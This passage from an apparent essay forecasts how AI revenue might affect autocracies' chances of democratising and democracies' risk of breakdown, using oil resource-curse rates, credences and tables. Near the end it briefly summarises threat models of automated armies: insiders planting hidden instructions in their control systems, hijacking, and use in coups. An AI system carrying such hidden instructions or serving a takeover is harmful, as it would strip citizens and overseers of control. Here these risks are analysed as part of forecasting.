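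Still, we can't treat oil's effect as a minimum for AI's, because some important differences between the two push the other way. Competition could wipe out AI rents, private owners could keep them from the government, and a foreign supplier could switch off an autocrat's models. No one has measured these effects against the ones Drago and Laine emphasise, so we don't know the net effect.

The objection also draws on a different kind of evidence, reasoning about armies and machines. An automated army would obey orders a human army might refuse. This is a good reason to worry, but the regressions on oil states don't make it any more likely to be true.

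### A forecast for an autocracy

Consider an autocracy whose government gets most of its revenue from AI, and ask how likely it is to become a democracy within ten years. The rates for autocracies without and with significant oil give

1 − (1 − 0.0370)¹⁰ = 31%

1 − (1 − 0.0156)¹⁰ = 15%

The forecast is 31% if the resource curse is irrelevant to this country and 15% if AI rents have exactly the effect that oil appears to have had. Most forecasters should be between the two, and we can find where by adding one assumption at a time, as Boyarsky and colleagues recommend.

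The first assumption concerns oil. The two rates come from a raw comparison, and oil autocracies differ from other autocracies in many ways. Say we have a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 that oil caused the gap. Then the forecast for another oil autocracy would be

31.4% − 0.6 × 16.9 points = 21%

Next comes transfer. Suppose we have a credence of 0.3 that, if oil did cause the gap, AI rents would cause the same one. The forecast for the AI autocracy is

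31.4% − 0.6 × 0.3 × 16.9 points = 28%

So the evidence from oil lowers the forecast by only 3 points. Both credences are illustrative, and people who have read the same studies could reasonably choose others. The table shows how the forecast changes.

| Credence that oil caused the gap | Transfer 0.1 | Transfer 0.3 | Transfer 0.6 | Transfer 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 31% | 30% | 28% | 27% |
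| 0.6 | 30% | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 27% | 22% | 18% |

The forecast gets close to the oil rate only when both credences are high. Proving that oil caused the whole gap would lower the forecast from 28% to 26%, while showing that AI rents work just like oil rents would lower it to 21%, even with the doubts about oil unresolved. One good study of how governments behave when AI revenue replaces taxes could therefore help a forecaster more than another regression on the same oil states.

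The forecast changes little if we use larger producers. Autocracies with more than $500 of oil income per person democratised at a rate of 0.74% a year, against 3.51% for other autocracies. Over ten years, those rates give chances of 7% and 30%. Multiplying the credences of 0.6 and 0.3 puts a weight of 0.18 on the lower chance, which makes the forecast 26%.

Assuming that AI would be worse than oil also changes the forecast little. Suppose that AI rents rule out democratisation whenever the effect is real and transfers. The credence for that is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the forecast is 0.82 × 31.4%, or 26% again. Someone who thinks the true figure is 5% may be right, but they must be relying on evidence about AI, such as what surveillance can do, and should defend that evidence directly.

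The choice of starting rate affects the forecast far more than any of these adjustments. The 3.70% rate comes from 1981 to 2002, which includes the collapse of communism. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies without much oil democratised at 1.67% a year, or about 15% in ten years, and oil producers did no worse. If the next decade resembles that earlier period, the forecast should start at about 15%, and there may be no difference between oil producers and other autocracies to apply to AI. Drago and Laine note that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the 19th year in a row, so a low starting rate is quite plausible. The choice of period changes the forecast by 16 points, about five times as much as the adjustment for AI rents.

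### Why there is almost no number for an established democracy

The same calculation doesn't work for a country that is already a democracy. The rates measure how often autocracies became democracies, and reversing them would not give the risk that a democracy breaks down. To estimate that risk, we would need to observe democracies that lived on resource rents, and there are hardly any.

A forecaster would learn almost nothing from applying Lall's oil estimates to AI. For each doubling of oil income, Lall's 95% range for richer democracies runs from 14% lower yearly odds of breakdown to 41% higher. If an established democracy starts with a 0.1% yearly risk of breakdown, its ten-year risk is about 1%. Going from $10 of rent per person to about $10,000 takes ten doublings, which would multiply the yearly odds by 0.86¹⁰ = 0.22 at the low end of the range and by 1.41¹⁰ = 31 at the high end. The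 ten-year risk could therefore be anything from 0.2% to 26%, and even that range assumes that AI rents resemble oil rents.

Whether the lack of a measured effect is good news depends on what the studies would have found if there were a danger. A forecaster might think there is a 20% chance that large AI rents would seriously endanger an established democracy, and then learn that studies of oil found no effect on democracies.

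| | Chance of finding no effect if rents are safe | Chance of finding no effect if rents are dangerous | Your new estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many democracies lived on rents | 90% | 10% | 3% |
| Hardly any did | 90% | 80% | 18% |

In the first row, finding no effect is strong evidence against the danger, because the studies would probably have detected it. The second row is closer to the studies we have, which would probably have found nothing whether or not the danger is real, so their result should barely change your mind. The percentages are invented, but similar ones would lead to the same conclusion.

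The forecast for autocracies falls only from 31% to 28% because the evidence is weak, not because AI rents would do only slight harm. The fall is an average of two cases. There is an 18% chance that AI rents do as much harm as oil seems to have done, which lowers the country's prospects by 17 points, and an 82% chance that the oil gap is no guide to their effect, which leaves the forecast at 31%. Better evidence could make the adjustment much larger or remove it.

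Established democracies also face risks that have little to do with government revenue. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how an automated army could make coups more likely. Insiders could plant hidden instructions in the systems that control it, hackers could take it over, or an elected leader could turn it against the constitution. They also think a leading company might build its own automated force. No oil state has had such an army, so the oil data give no reason to raise or lower estimates of these risks.

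A commenter in the forum thread about *The Intelligence Curse* argued that coups, propaganda and lobbying that use AI are much more likely to end human control than slow economic pressure is. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier once people no longer matter to the economy. Both could be true, in which case someone forecasting a democracy's future should estimate the risk of a coup from what is known about armies and AI systems, then ask how much citizens' loss of economic leverage would add to that risk. The oil studies help a little with the second step, mainly through their evidence on taxation, but not with the first.

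*Position* argues that governments must pass a token tax before they lose all their incentives to look after their citizens. A modest chance of a harm that is hard to reverse may be enough reason to act early, whether or not the resource curse is real. But oil states give little support to the claim that governments would lose all these incentives. Oman's rulers hardly needed taxpayers, yet they built schools because they feared a revolution.
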